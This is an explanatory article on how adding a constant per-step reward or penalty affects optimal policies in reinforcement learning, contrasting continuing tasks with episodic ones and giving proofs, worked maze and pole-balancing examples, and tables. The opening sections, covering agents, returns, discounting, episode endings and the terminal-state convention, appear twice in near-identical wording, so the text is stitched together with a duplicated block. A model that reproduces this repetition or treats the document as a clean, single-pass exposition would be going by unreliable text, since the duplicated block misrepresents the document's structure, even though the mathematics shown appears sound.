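# Constant per-step rewards and penalties in episodic reinforcement learning

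## Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program receives after every action. People who design such tasks often add the same fixed amount, the per-step constant c, to every reward. Some choose a negative c, hoping that the program will finish sooner, and others choose a positive c, hoping that it will keep going. Adding c changes what the program should do in some tasks but not in others, even though c is the same whatever the program does. Whether it does depends a lot on how the task ends.

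### Agent, state, action and reward

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the state, which is the situation it faces, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. In a maze, for example, the state could be the agent's square and the actions could be moves to neighbouring squares. A step need not last a fixed amount of time, and can instead be a move in a board game or a stroke in golf.

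The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to experience.

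The reward defines the task, so Sutton and Barto place the computation of rewards outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it is inside the same robot. An agent that could set its own rewards would have no task. They also advise designers to use the reward to express what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. A constant per-step penalty is part of the goal if the designer cares about time, but it is closer to a hint about method if the designer only hopes it will make the agent learn faster.

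### Return, discounting and value

What the agent tries to maximize is the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. In many tasks the designer also applies a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The discounted return from step t is then

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the agent is completely short-sighted. The same formula has a compact form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁: the return now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

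Discounting keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity if γ = 1, but to 1/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Discounting also makes earlier rewards count for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A discount factor below 1 therefore puts mild pressure on the agent to reach a reward early, even without a per-step penalty. It also makes a penalty count for less the longer the agent delays it. Murphy adds that γ can be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

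The value of a state under a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. The value of an action in that state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Sutton and Barto note that a process with finitely many states, actions and rewards always has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

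### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Some tasks, called continuing tasks, have no natural end, so rewards keep arriving. Examples are regulating a chemical plant or operating a robot with a long working life. Other tasks break up into separate runs, called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode begins in a start state and ends in a terminal state. The agent then returns to a start state, and the next episode begins the same way regardless of how the last one ended.

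The episode length, T, is the number of steps in an episode, including the step that ends it. In some tasks T is the same every time. Murphy calls a task with a fixed and known length a finite horizon problem. The Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks that *dm_control* (2020) describes, uses episodes of fixed length. Its tasks have no terminal states, and in principle the agent should perform well forever. Because an endless return can't be measured, the suite scores agents on episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. Nearly all of its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a total score lies between 0 and 1,000. An agent gets the same number of steps however well or badly it performs.

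In many other tasks, the length depends on what the agent does. A good route gets the agent out of a maze sooner, and a careless move can lose a game in a few turns. Murphy mentions a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends partly on the chatbot's decisions and partly on the user's replies. Control theorists call these first-exit problems, and *dm_control* lists them beside finite-horizon and infinite-horizon ones. Chance may also affect an episode's length, but the effect of a per-step constant depends on whether the agent can influence T, not merely on whether T varies.

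### What comes after the end

To avoid separate definitions of return for tasks that end and tasks that do not, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a special state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of zero on every step. For example, if an episode lasts three steps and gives +1 on each, its rewards are +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. The sum is 3 whether one adds up the first three rewards or the whole infinite sequence. The two sums are also equal when rewards are discounted.

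The convention is widespread. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) also defines every action in the terminal state as returning the agent to that state with a reward of 0, and notes that the value of a terminal state is therefore always 0. Control theorists usually minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, but they use the same convention. For example, *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) defines its terminating state as one in which the system remains at cost 0.

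White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, considers a chain of three states in which the agent can move left or right. Every step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and moving right from the third state ends the episode. Under the policy of always moving right, the third state has a value of −1 because one step remains, the second has a value of −2, and the first has a value of −3. If the agent instead goes left from the second state and then follows the policy, it receives −1 for that step and a total of −3 from the first state onward, so going left has a value of −4, compared with −2 for going right. All of these values depend on the convention that the value at the end of the episode is zero.

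White points out that the final loop, as drawn, would never let the agent begin another episode, and that in practice the software "teleports" the agent back to a start state. She therefore proposes that the last move lead straight to the start state, as in a continuing task, but with a discount factor of 0 for that one move. Rewards from the next episode are then multiplied by 0, so the return of the finished episode is the same as with the loop.

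That zero is the value of the time after the episode ends, on the same scale as every other number in the task, though it is easy to mistake for the absence of a value. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, an online note on the mathematics of reward constants, illustrates how a designer can go wrong by overlooking this.

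## Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after every action. People who design these tasks often add the same fixed amount, called the per-step constant c, to every reward. Some use a small negative c, hoping the program will finish sooner, and others use a small positive c, hoping it will keep going. Although c is the same whatever the program does, in some tasks it changes what the program should do. Whether it does depends heavily on how the task ends.

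### Agent, state, action and reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the state, which is the situation it faces, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. In a maze, for example, the state could be the agent's square, and the actions could be moves to neighbouring squares. A step can be a fixed interval of time, a move in a board game or a stroke in golf.

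The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to experience.

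Because the reward defines the task, Sutton and Barto place its computation outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it sits inside the same robot. They also advise designers to use the reward to express what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game. A constant per-step penalty is part of the goal if the designer cares about time, but it is closer to a hint about method if the designer only hopes it will speed up learning.

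### Return, discounting and value

What the agent tries to maximize is the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. In many tasks the designer also applies a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The discounted return from step t is then

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the agent is completely short-sighted. The formula also has a compact form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁: the return now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

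Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when they go on for ever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity if γ = 1, but to 1/(1 − γ) if γ is smaller, or 100 when γ = 0.99. Discounting also affects behaviour, because earlier rewards count for more. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore gives the agent a mild incentive to reach a reward early, even without a per-step penalty. It also gives the agent an incentive to delay penalties, since a later penalty is discounted more.

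The value of a state under a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Sutton and Barto note that every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

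### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Some tasks break up into separate runs, called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode begins in a start state and ends in a terminal state, after which the agent returns to a start state. How one episode ends has no effect on how the next begins. Other tasks, called continuing tasks, have no natural end. For example, a controller that regulates an industrial process, or a robot with a long working life, keeps running and receiving rewards.

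The episode length, T, is the number of steps in an episode, including the step that ends it. In some tasks T is the same every time, and Murphy calls a task with a fixed and known length a finite horizon problem. Episodes have a fixed length in the Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks that *dm_control* (2020) describes. Its tasks have no terminal states, and in principle the agent should perform well for ever. Because endless returns are difficult to measure, the suite scores agents on episodes of 1,000 steps, however well or badly they perform. Nearly all of its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a total score lies between 0 and 1,000.

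In many other tasks, the length depends on what the agent does. A good route gets the agent out of a maze sooner, and a careless move can lose a game in a few turns. Murphy gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends partly on the chatbot's decisions and partly on the user's replies. Chance may also affect the length of an episode, but the important question is whether the agent can influence it. In control theory, tasks that stop when the system reaches a certain state are called first-exit problems, which *dm_control* lists alongside finite-horizon and infinite-horizon problems.

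### What comes after the end

To avoid separate definitions of return for tasks that stop and tasks that do not, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a special state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of zero each time. For example, if an episode lasts three steps and gives +1 on each, its rewards are +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The sum is 3 whether one adds up the first three rewards or the whole infinite sequence, and the two sums still agree under discounting.

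Papers commonly treat a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) describes it this way and adds that the values of a terminal state are therefore always 0. Control theorists, who usually minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, use the same convention. For example, *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) defines its terminating state as one in which the system remains at cost 0.

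White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a chain of three states along which the agent can move left or right. Every step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and moving right from the third state ends the episode. The value at the end of the episode is zero, so under the policy of always moving right, the third state has a value of −1, the second −2 and the first −3. If the agent instead moves left from the second state and then follows the policy, it receives a reward of −1 and reaches the first state, which has a value of −3. Moving left from the second state therefore has a value of −4, compared with −2 for moving right.

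White points out that in practice the agent jumps back to a start state and begins another episode instead of staying in the final loop. She therefore proposes that the last move lead straight to the start state, with a discount factor of 0. Rewards from the next episode are then multiplied by zero and add nothing to the return of the finished one, so that return is the same as with the loop.

That zero is a value on the same scale as every other number in the task, though it is easy to mistake for the absence of a value. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, an online note on the mathematics of reward constants, shows how this can mislead a designer. An agent in a grid receives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, including the loop after the goal. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so the goal should give 0, every other square −1, and the loop −1 at every step forever.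 But the software stops the episode at the goal, so the agent never receives the penalties in the loop, and the time after the end still counts as 0. The designer has shifted every reward except those after the end, and may be optimizing a different objective from the one intended.

### A maze and a pole

A maze is the standard example of a per-step penalty. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that receives −1 for every step before it escapes. If it escapes in T steps, its undiscounted return is −T. A 10-step route scores −10 and a 30-step route scores −30, so the faster escape has the higher return, which is what the designer wants. A negative per-step constant like this is a living penalty. The name echoes the "living" reward in *Markov Decision Processes*, Klein and Abbeel's lecture slides for a Berkeley course on artificial intelligence. Their grid world has a small living reward at each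 step, which can be negative, and large rewards, good or bad, at the end.

In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, uses the plain sum of rewards as the return, and finds that the robot does not improve. They leave the explanation to the reader, but part of the reason is that every run that escapes has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favour shorter routes. A constant penalty on each step gives shorter routes a higher return. Another of their examples treats golf this way, with a reward of −1 for each stroke. A player who uses only the putter needs six strokes from the tee and scores −6, while two drives and a putt score −3.

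Pole-balancing calls for the opposite sign, a positive per-step constant known as a survival bonus, because the designer wants the episode to last. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole from falling. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a version in a common software library of practice tasks. The agent earns +1 for every step, including the one that ends the episode. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the centre of the cart reaches the edge of the display. A time limit imposed from outside also cuts the episode off at 500 steps, which is a different kind of ending from a fall. Up to that limit the undiscounted return is T, so a policy that keeps the pole up for 400 steps scores twice as much as one that manages 200.

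The pole-balancing task also shows that adding a constant to every reward can change which attempts the agent prefers. Sutton and Barto give two ways to reward the task. In the first, each attempt is an episode, and the agent receives +1 for every step without a failure. In the second, the task continues forever with discounting, and the agent receives −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise. Both reward the agent for keeping the pole up as long as possible. If a failure in the first scheme gives 0, the two sets of rewards differ by exactly 1 at every step. But if the second set is used with separate episodes and no discounting, every attempt that ends in a fall has a return of −1, whether the pole fell at step 10 or step 400, so the agent has no reason to prefer the longer attempt. Discounting restores the preference because a later penalty weighs less.

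In two consecutive exercises, Sutton and Barto ask how adding a constant c to every reward affects state values in a continuing task, and whether it would have any effect in an episodic task such as running a maze. Together, the exercises raise a question that anyone designing a living penalty or a survival bonus has to answer: when does adding the same amount to every step's reward change which policy is best?

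## Why the constant cancels in endless tasks and not in episodes

Adding the same amount to every reward can change which policy is best only if some policies collect that amount more often than others, or sooner when rewards are discounted. In an endless task, every policy collects it at every step, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but in a maze the agent stops collecting it on leaving, so the total depends on the length of the route. Sutton and Barto cover both cases in exercises 3.15 and 3.16 of their textbook's second edition.

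### Endless tasks

Exercise 3.15 uses a grid of 25 squares in which the agent moves about forever, with γ = 0.9. The reward is 10 for leaving a special square A, 5 for leaving another square B, −1 for bumping into the edge, and 0 for every other move. Sutton and Barto ask whether the signs of these rewards matter or only the differences between them, and then ask for a proof that adding c to every reward adds the same amount to the value of every state.

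If G′ₜ is the return after the change, then

G′ₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ + c) + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + c) + γ²(Rₜ₊₃ + c) + …

G′ₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …) + c(1 + γ + γ² + …)

G′ₜ = Gₜ + c/(1 − γ)

The last term does not depend on the state, the actions or the original rewards. Since a value is an expected return, the value of every state under every policy rises by c/(1 − γ), and the difference in value between any two policies stays the same.

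For an agent that moves around this grid at random, Sutton and Barto give values of 8.8 for A, 5.3 for B and −2.0 for the worst corner. Suppose the designer adds 1 to every reward. Bumping into the edge now gives a reward of 0, an ordinary move gives 1, and leaving A gives 11. Each value rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, to 18.8, 15.3 and 8.0. None of the rewards is negative any more, but A is still worth 3.5 more than B, because only the differences between rewards affect how the states compare in this task.

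The same shift applies to the values under the best policy. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* shows this with the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

q(s, a) = E[R + γ max q(s′, a′)]

Suppose that adding c to every reward raises every action value by the same amount k. The best action in each state does not change, so the right-hand side of the Bellman equation rises by c + γk and the left-hand side by k. The two sides remain equal if k = c + γk, which gives k = c/(1 − γ), as before. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) has the same result in a different form, in which adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by exactly c. This leaves the advantage of each action (its value minus the value of the state) unchanged.

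Some researchers judge policies in continuing tasks by their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) defines this average as the limit of the expected total reward over n steps, divided by n, as n grows. Adding c to each reward adds nc to the total and therefore c to the average, under every policy. The paper's example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the move from A to B has a reward of 3 and the other two moves have a reward of 0, so the average is 1. With c = 2, the rewards become 5, 2 and 2, and the average becomes 3. With γ = 0.8, the discounted values of A, B and C each rise by c/(1 − γ) = 10, from 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 to 16.15, 13.93 and 14.92.

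### Episodes of equal length

Now suppose that every episode lasts exactly H steps, whatever the agent does. Without discounting, the constant adds c to each of H rewards, so every policy gains cH. With discounting, every policy gains

c(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

Episodes in the Control Suite last 1,000 steps, so adding a constant 0.1 to the reward at each step would raise every policy's undiscounted total by 100.

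In an episode, unlike an endless task, only H − t steps remain at step t, so the gain from then on is c(H − t) without discounting, and it shrinks as the episode goes on. TUM's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, from a 2009/10 course in Munich, does not account for this. It adapts Sutton and Barto's exercises but applies the proof to an undiscounted episode of length τ. The exercise is to show that adding C to every reward adds a single constant K to the values of all states. By the worksheet's own definition of the return, the gain is C(τ − t). If τ = 10, the gain is 10C at the start and only C before the last step, so no single K exists.

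Adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the ranking of policies if τ is the same for all of them, because any two policies that start in the same state at the same time have equally many steps left. But the worksheet describes a task with a goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, τ depends on the policy, and the constant can change the ranking.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the set of optimal policies if, for each state, all possible trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from that state have the same length. Continuing tasks and fixed-horizon tasks meet this condition. They call a task variable-horizon if trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state.

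The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because episode length can vary by chance without changing how policies rank. Suppose a game ends with probability 1 in 100 after every move, whatever the player does. Some episodes last three steps and others three hundred, but the expected length is 100 under every policy, so the constant adds 100c to every policy's expected return. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 50c to each.

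### Episodes whose length depends on the policy

For the episodic task of Exercise 3.16, the derivation starts in the same way as before, but the sum now stops at the last step, T:

G′₀ = (R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(R_T + c)

G′₀ = G₀ + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

G′₀ = G₀ + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 1, the last line is G₀ + cT. Since T can vary between episodes, the gain of a policy is an average over the episodes it produces, which is c·E[T] without discounting and c·E[(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)] with discounting. Both expectations depend on the policy if the policy affects episode length.

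Ghugare's worked answer to the exercise, in *Chapter 3 solutions*, points out that the start state gains more from the constant than a state just before the end, so the relative values of states can change. This is correct, but it does not settle whether the agent should behave differently. When all episodes have the same length, the start state also gains more than later states, yet the best policy stays the same. The constant can change the best policy only if it adds different amounts to the returns of two policies that start from the same state.

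In a maze with two exits, the near exit is 3 steps away and gives a reward of 5, and the far exit is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 8. All other rewards are zero. Without discounting, the return is 5 for the near exit and 8 for the far exit, so the far exit is better. If the designer adds −1 to every reward, including the last, the returns become 5 − 3 = 2 for the near exit and 8 − 10 = −2 for the far exit. The near exit is now better, even though the designer changed every reward by the same amount.

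Adding a positive constant can also reverse which of two policies is better. If the near exit is 3 steps away and pays 8, and the far exit is 10 steps away and pays 5, the agent should take the near one. Adding 1 to every reward gives 8 + 3 = 11 for the near exit and 5 + 10 = 15 for the far one. Knox and colleagues describe a more drastic case, a grid world in which the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 adds 2 to every reward. The return of a T-step episode then changes from −T to −T + 2T = T, so any optimal policy avoids the goal.

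With discounting, the gain depends on how episode lengths are distributed as well as on their average, because later steps count for less. Take γ = 0.9 and c = 1, and compare a policy that always finishes in 10 steps with one that finishes in either 1 step or 19, with equal probability. Both take 10 steps on average, so without discounting both would gain 10 on average. With discounting, the first policy gains (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 6.5. The second gains 1 in its short episodes and about 8.6 in its long ones, which averages about 4.8. A positive constant therefore favours the first policy, and a negative constant favours the second.

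### The missing payments after the end

The endless and episodic cases differ only after step T. In the episodic case, the end is followed by a loop of zero rewards, and the designer's constant is not added to those rewards.

This can be checked by paying the constant in the loop as well. The first payment there arrives one step after the end and carries a weight of γᵀ. The payments in the loop are therefore worth cγᵀ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = cγᵀ/(1 − γ) at the start of the episode. Adding this to the gain during the episode gives

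c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + cγᵀ/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The gain no longer depends on the episode length, so every policy gains the same amount as in an endless task. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* gives the same requirement in terms of values, which is that the value of the loop has to rise by c/(1 − γ), as all the other values do.

The two-exit maze shows both effects in numbers. With γ = 0.99 and the original payments of 5 and 8, the far exit is again better at first:

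| | Near exit (3 steps) | Far exit (10 steps) | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original return | 4.90 | 7.31 | Far |
| With −1 on every step of the episode | 1.93 | −2.25 | Near |
| With −1 in the loop after the end as well | −95.10 | −92.69 | Far |

In the last row both returns are exactly 100 lower than in the first, so the far exit leads by 2.41 in both.

Without discounting, this repair fails because a constant repeated in an endless loop adds up to infinity. The designer can instead choose a fixed number of steps N, at least the length of the longest episode, and count c for all N steps even if the episode ends early, which adds cN to every policy's return.

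The same equation shows that a living penalty is equivalent to a reward for finishing. Adding c to the reward on every step, before and after the end, changes no ranking. Adding c only before the end therefore produces the same rankings as adding −c only on the steps after it. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, the agent should behave exactly as if the per-step rewards were unchanged and it received a single reward of 100, one step after the end, however the episode ended. Likewise, a survival bonus of 1 is equivalent to a single penalty of 100 at that step.

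The constant has an effect in episodic tasks because rewards after the end count as zero, not because the agent returns to a start state. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) turned several standard episodic tasks into continuing ones. In tasks with simulated walking robots, for instance, they removed the time limit and treated the reset after a fall as an ordinary step with a penalty of 10. The rewards after the reset still count, so a robot that falls keeps collecting c, and the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value. White's reset has a discount factor of 0, which cuts off those later rewards, so the constant's effect remains.

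The constant also cancels if the agent maximizes its average reward per step over many episodes. Suppose the agent restarts the undiscounted maze immediately after each exit. The near exit yields 5/3, or about 1.67 per step, and the far exit yields 8/10, or 0.8. The near exit is better even without the constant, because the agent can use it more often. Adding −1 to every reward lowers these rates to about 0.67 and −0.2, so their order doesn't change. Whether the constant matters in this maze therefore depends on whether the designer cares about total reward per episode or reward per step.

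### Multiplying the rewards, or paying once per episode

Multiplying every reward by a positive number α preserves the ranking of policies in all of these tasks, because it multiplies every return by α, whatever the length of the episode. The loop after the end needs no special treatment, since its zero rewards stay zero. A problem set from Stanford's *CS234*, a reinforcement learning course, uses this scaling to keep values within a convenient range. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, multiplying them by (1 − γ) and dividing by the maximum puts all values between 0 and 1. With a maximum of 10 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.01. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking, and zero would make all policies equal.

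Adding a fixed sum β once per episode is also harmless, as long as every policy receives it with the same weight. *Learning to Compress Graphs via Dual Agents for Consistent Topological Robustness Evaluation* (2025) adjusts the range of a substitute for the true return by multiplying its total over a whole trajectory by α and adding β. The expected return J of each policy becomes αJ + β, so the order of policies does not change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) similarly proves that a positive linear change in expected returns preserves any preference between two sets of behaviour. Both results concern changes to returns. If the designer instead multiplies each reward by α and adds c, the undiscounted return over T steps becomes αG + cT, so two episodes with the same G but different lengths get different totals.

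Under discounting, the effect of a one-time reward β depends on when the agent receives it. It adds β to every return if it comes on the first step, but βγᵀ⁻¹ if it comes on the last. The second amount is larger for shorter episodes, so it encourages the agent to finish early. Even without discounting, a reward on the last step affects policies differently if some of them never finish, because those policies never receive it.

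| Change | New return of an episode | Endless tasks | Episodes of equal length | Length depends on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by α > 0 | αG | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Add β once, on the first step | G + β | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Add c on every step | G + cT, or G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with discounting | Same order | Same order | Order can change |

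### The claim that linear changes never matter

Researchers often describe a positive linear change of the reward, from r to αr + c with α > 0, as harmless without mentioning how the task ends. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a well-known source for this claim, lists "the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" in its abstract among the changes that preserve the optimal policy. The abstract then adds potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a score that the designer assigns to each state.

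Utility theory helps explain where the claim goes wrong. It assigns one number to each whole outcome, so a linear change adds its constant once per outcome. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is adding a constant to the return. When a decision takes a single step (T = 1), adding c to every reward does the same thing. In a maze, an outcome is an entire route, so adding c to every reward adds it ten times to a ten-step route and three times to a three-step route.

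The claim still appears in recent papers. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) states that an affine transformation with positive scaling, which multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant, "does not change the optimal policy". Its argument concerns discounted sums of rewards and holds if those sums never end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the change "standard" and makes the same exception for it as Ng, Harada and Russell. For potential-based shaping in episodic tasks, however, the paper does give a sufficient condition, which is that the potential is zero at every terminal state.

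Requiring the terminal state to have a score of zero also rules out the constant in episodic tasks. Potential-based shaping produces a per-step constant c if every state, including the terminal one, has a score of −c/(1 − γ). This works in an endless task. In an episodic task, setting the terminal score to zero means that the shaping no longer adds the same amount on every step.

Other sources correctly limit the claim to continuing tasks. *RL theory II* (TU Graz, 2012) includes an exercise on whether multiplying the rewards by a positive constant α, adding a constant c, or doing both can change the optimal policy, but only for a continuing task with γ < 1. None of these changes the optimal policy there, and doing both changes a state's value from V to αV + c/(1 − γ). Wan and colleagues state the limit more explicitly. When they tested how well learning algorithms cope with a common offset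 in the rewards, they noted that such a shift can only be applied to continuing tasks, because in episodic tasks "it changes the underlying problem".

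## How the size of the constant selects the length of the episode

When the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, a per-step constant c favors shorter episodes if it is negative and longer ones if it is positive. A small c may leave the best policy unchanged, but a larger penalty can make it best to hurry or give up, and a larger reward can make it best never to finish. How large c must be to change the best policy depends on how much other reward each alternative earns and how long it takes.

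### Four plans at different prices

Suppose an agent in a maze has four possible plans, and returns are undiscounted. The agent can quit on the first step, for a return of −6. It can walk to a near goal in 4 steps, for a return of 6, or to a far goal in 10 steps, for a return of 10. It can also wait until a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps, for a return of 0. Adding a constant c to every reward changes each plan's return by c times its number of steps.

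| Plan | Score | c = −5 | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | −6 + c | −11 | −7 | −6 | −5.9 | −5.8 |
| Near goal | 6 + 4c | −14 | 2 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Far goal | 10 + 10c | −40 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Wait | 100c | −500 | −100 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Two plans tie when c times the difference in their lengths cancels the difference in their returns without c. The far goal gives 4 more than the near goal but takes 6 more steps, so they tie at c = −4/6 = −2/3. The near goal gives 12 more than quitting but takes 3 more steps, so they tie at c = −12/3 = −4. Waiting gives 10 less than the far goal but lasts 90 steps longer, so they tie at c = 10/90 = 1/9. Quitting is therefore best below −4, the near goal from −4 to −2/3, the far goal from −2/3 to 1/9, and waiting above 1/9.

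The far goal is best at c = 0, and it stays best under a penalty of up to 2/3 per step or a bonus of up to 1/9. The limit on the bonus is lower because, compared with going to the far goal, the agent can shorten the episode by at most 9 steps but can wait and lengthen it by 90. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, waiting would become best once the bonus exceeded 10/990, or about 0.01. Without a time limit, waiting would be best under any positive c.

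Even the margin of 1/9 exists only because an agent that waits has to give up the goal. If it could wait beside the far goal and step onto it at step 100, it would collect the reward of 10 as well as the bonus for all 100 steps, so any positive c would make waiting better than going straight there.

### Why a larger constant never shortens the best episode

In the example, the best plan gets longer as c rises, from 1 step to 4, 10 and then 100. This holds in every undiscounted task where the best policies have finite expected returns and lengths. Take two constants, c₁ and a larger c₂. Let G₁ and T₁ be the expected original return and expected length of a policy that is best at c₁, and let G₂ and T₂ be the same quantities for a policy that is best at c₂. Because each policy is at least as good as the other at its own constant,

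G₁ + c₁T₁ ≥ G₂ + c₁T₂

G₂ + c₂T₂ ≥ G₁ + c₂T₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(c₂ − c₁)(T₂ − T₁) ≥ 0

Since c₂ is larger than c₁, T₂ cannot be smaller than T₁. T₁ and T₂ are expected lengths, so a single episode may by chance be shorter under the larger constant.

If c₁ is zero or more, the first inequality gives G₁ − G₂ ≥ c₁(T₂ − T₁) ≥ 0, so raising a bonus can never improve the original return. The second inequality implies the same for a heavier penalty. In the example, the original return is highest at c = 0, where it is 10. It falls to 6 and then −6 as the penalty grows, and to 0 once the bonus is large enough to make waiting best.

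With discounting, the proof still works if the discounted number of steps, (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), replaces the length. Raising c can then reduce the ordinary expected length. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a steady policy always lasts 10 steps and has an original return of 0, while a variable policy lasts 1 step or 21 steps with equal probability and has an original return of 1. At c = 0 the variable policy is better. At c = 1 the constant adds about 6.5 to the steady policy's return and only about 5.0 to the variable policy's, so the steady policy is better, with a return of about 6.5 compared with 6.0. Raising the bonus has therefore reduced the expected length under the better policy from 11 to 10.

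### The best score as a function of the constant

Without discounting, the score of any policy is a straight line when plotted against c. Its height at c = 0 is the original return, and its slope is the expected length. The best achievable score at each c is the height of the highest line:

V(c) = max (G + cT)

With finitely many policies, V consists of straight pieces. Each piece covers a range of c over which one policy is best, and its slope is that policy's expected length. In the four-plan example, the slopes are 1, 4, 10 and 100, and the pieces meet at c = −4, −2/3 and 1/9, where V is −10, 3.33 and 11.11 respectively.

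V is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The policy that is best at some c between c₁ and c₂ has a line that meets V at c and is no higher than V at c₁ and c₂, so the line joining V(c₁) to V(c₂) cannot pass below V(c). *Maximizing the Rate of Return*, a chapter on problems in which someone observes a sequence of payoffs and decides when to stop, proves the same property for a charge λ per unit of time. Since λ is −c, the best score in that problem falls as λ rises, and its slope is minus the expected duration.

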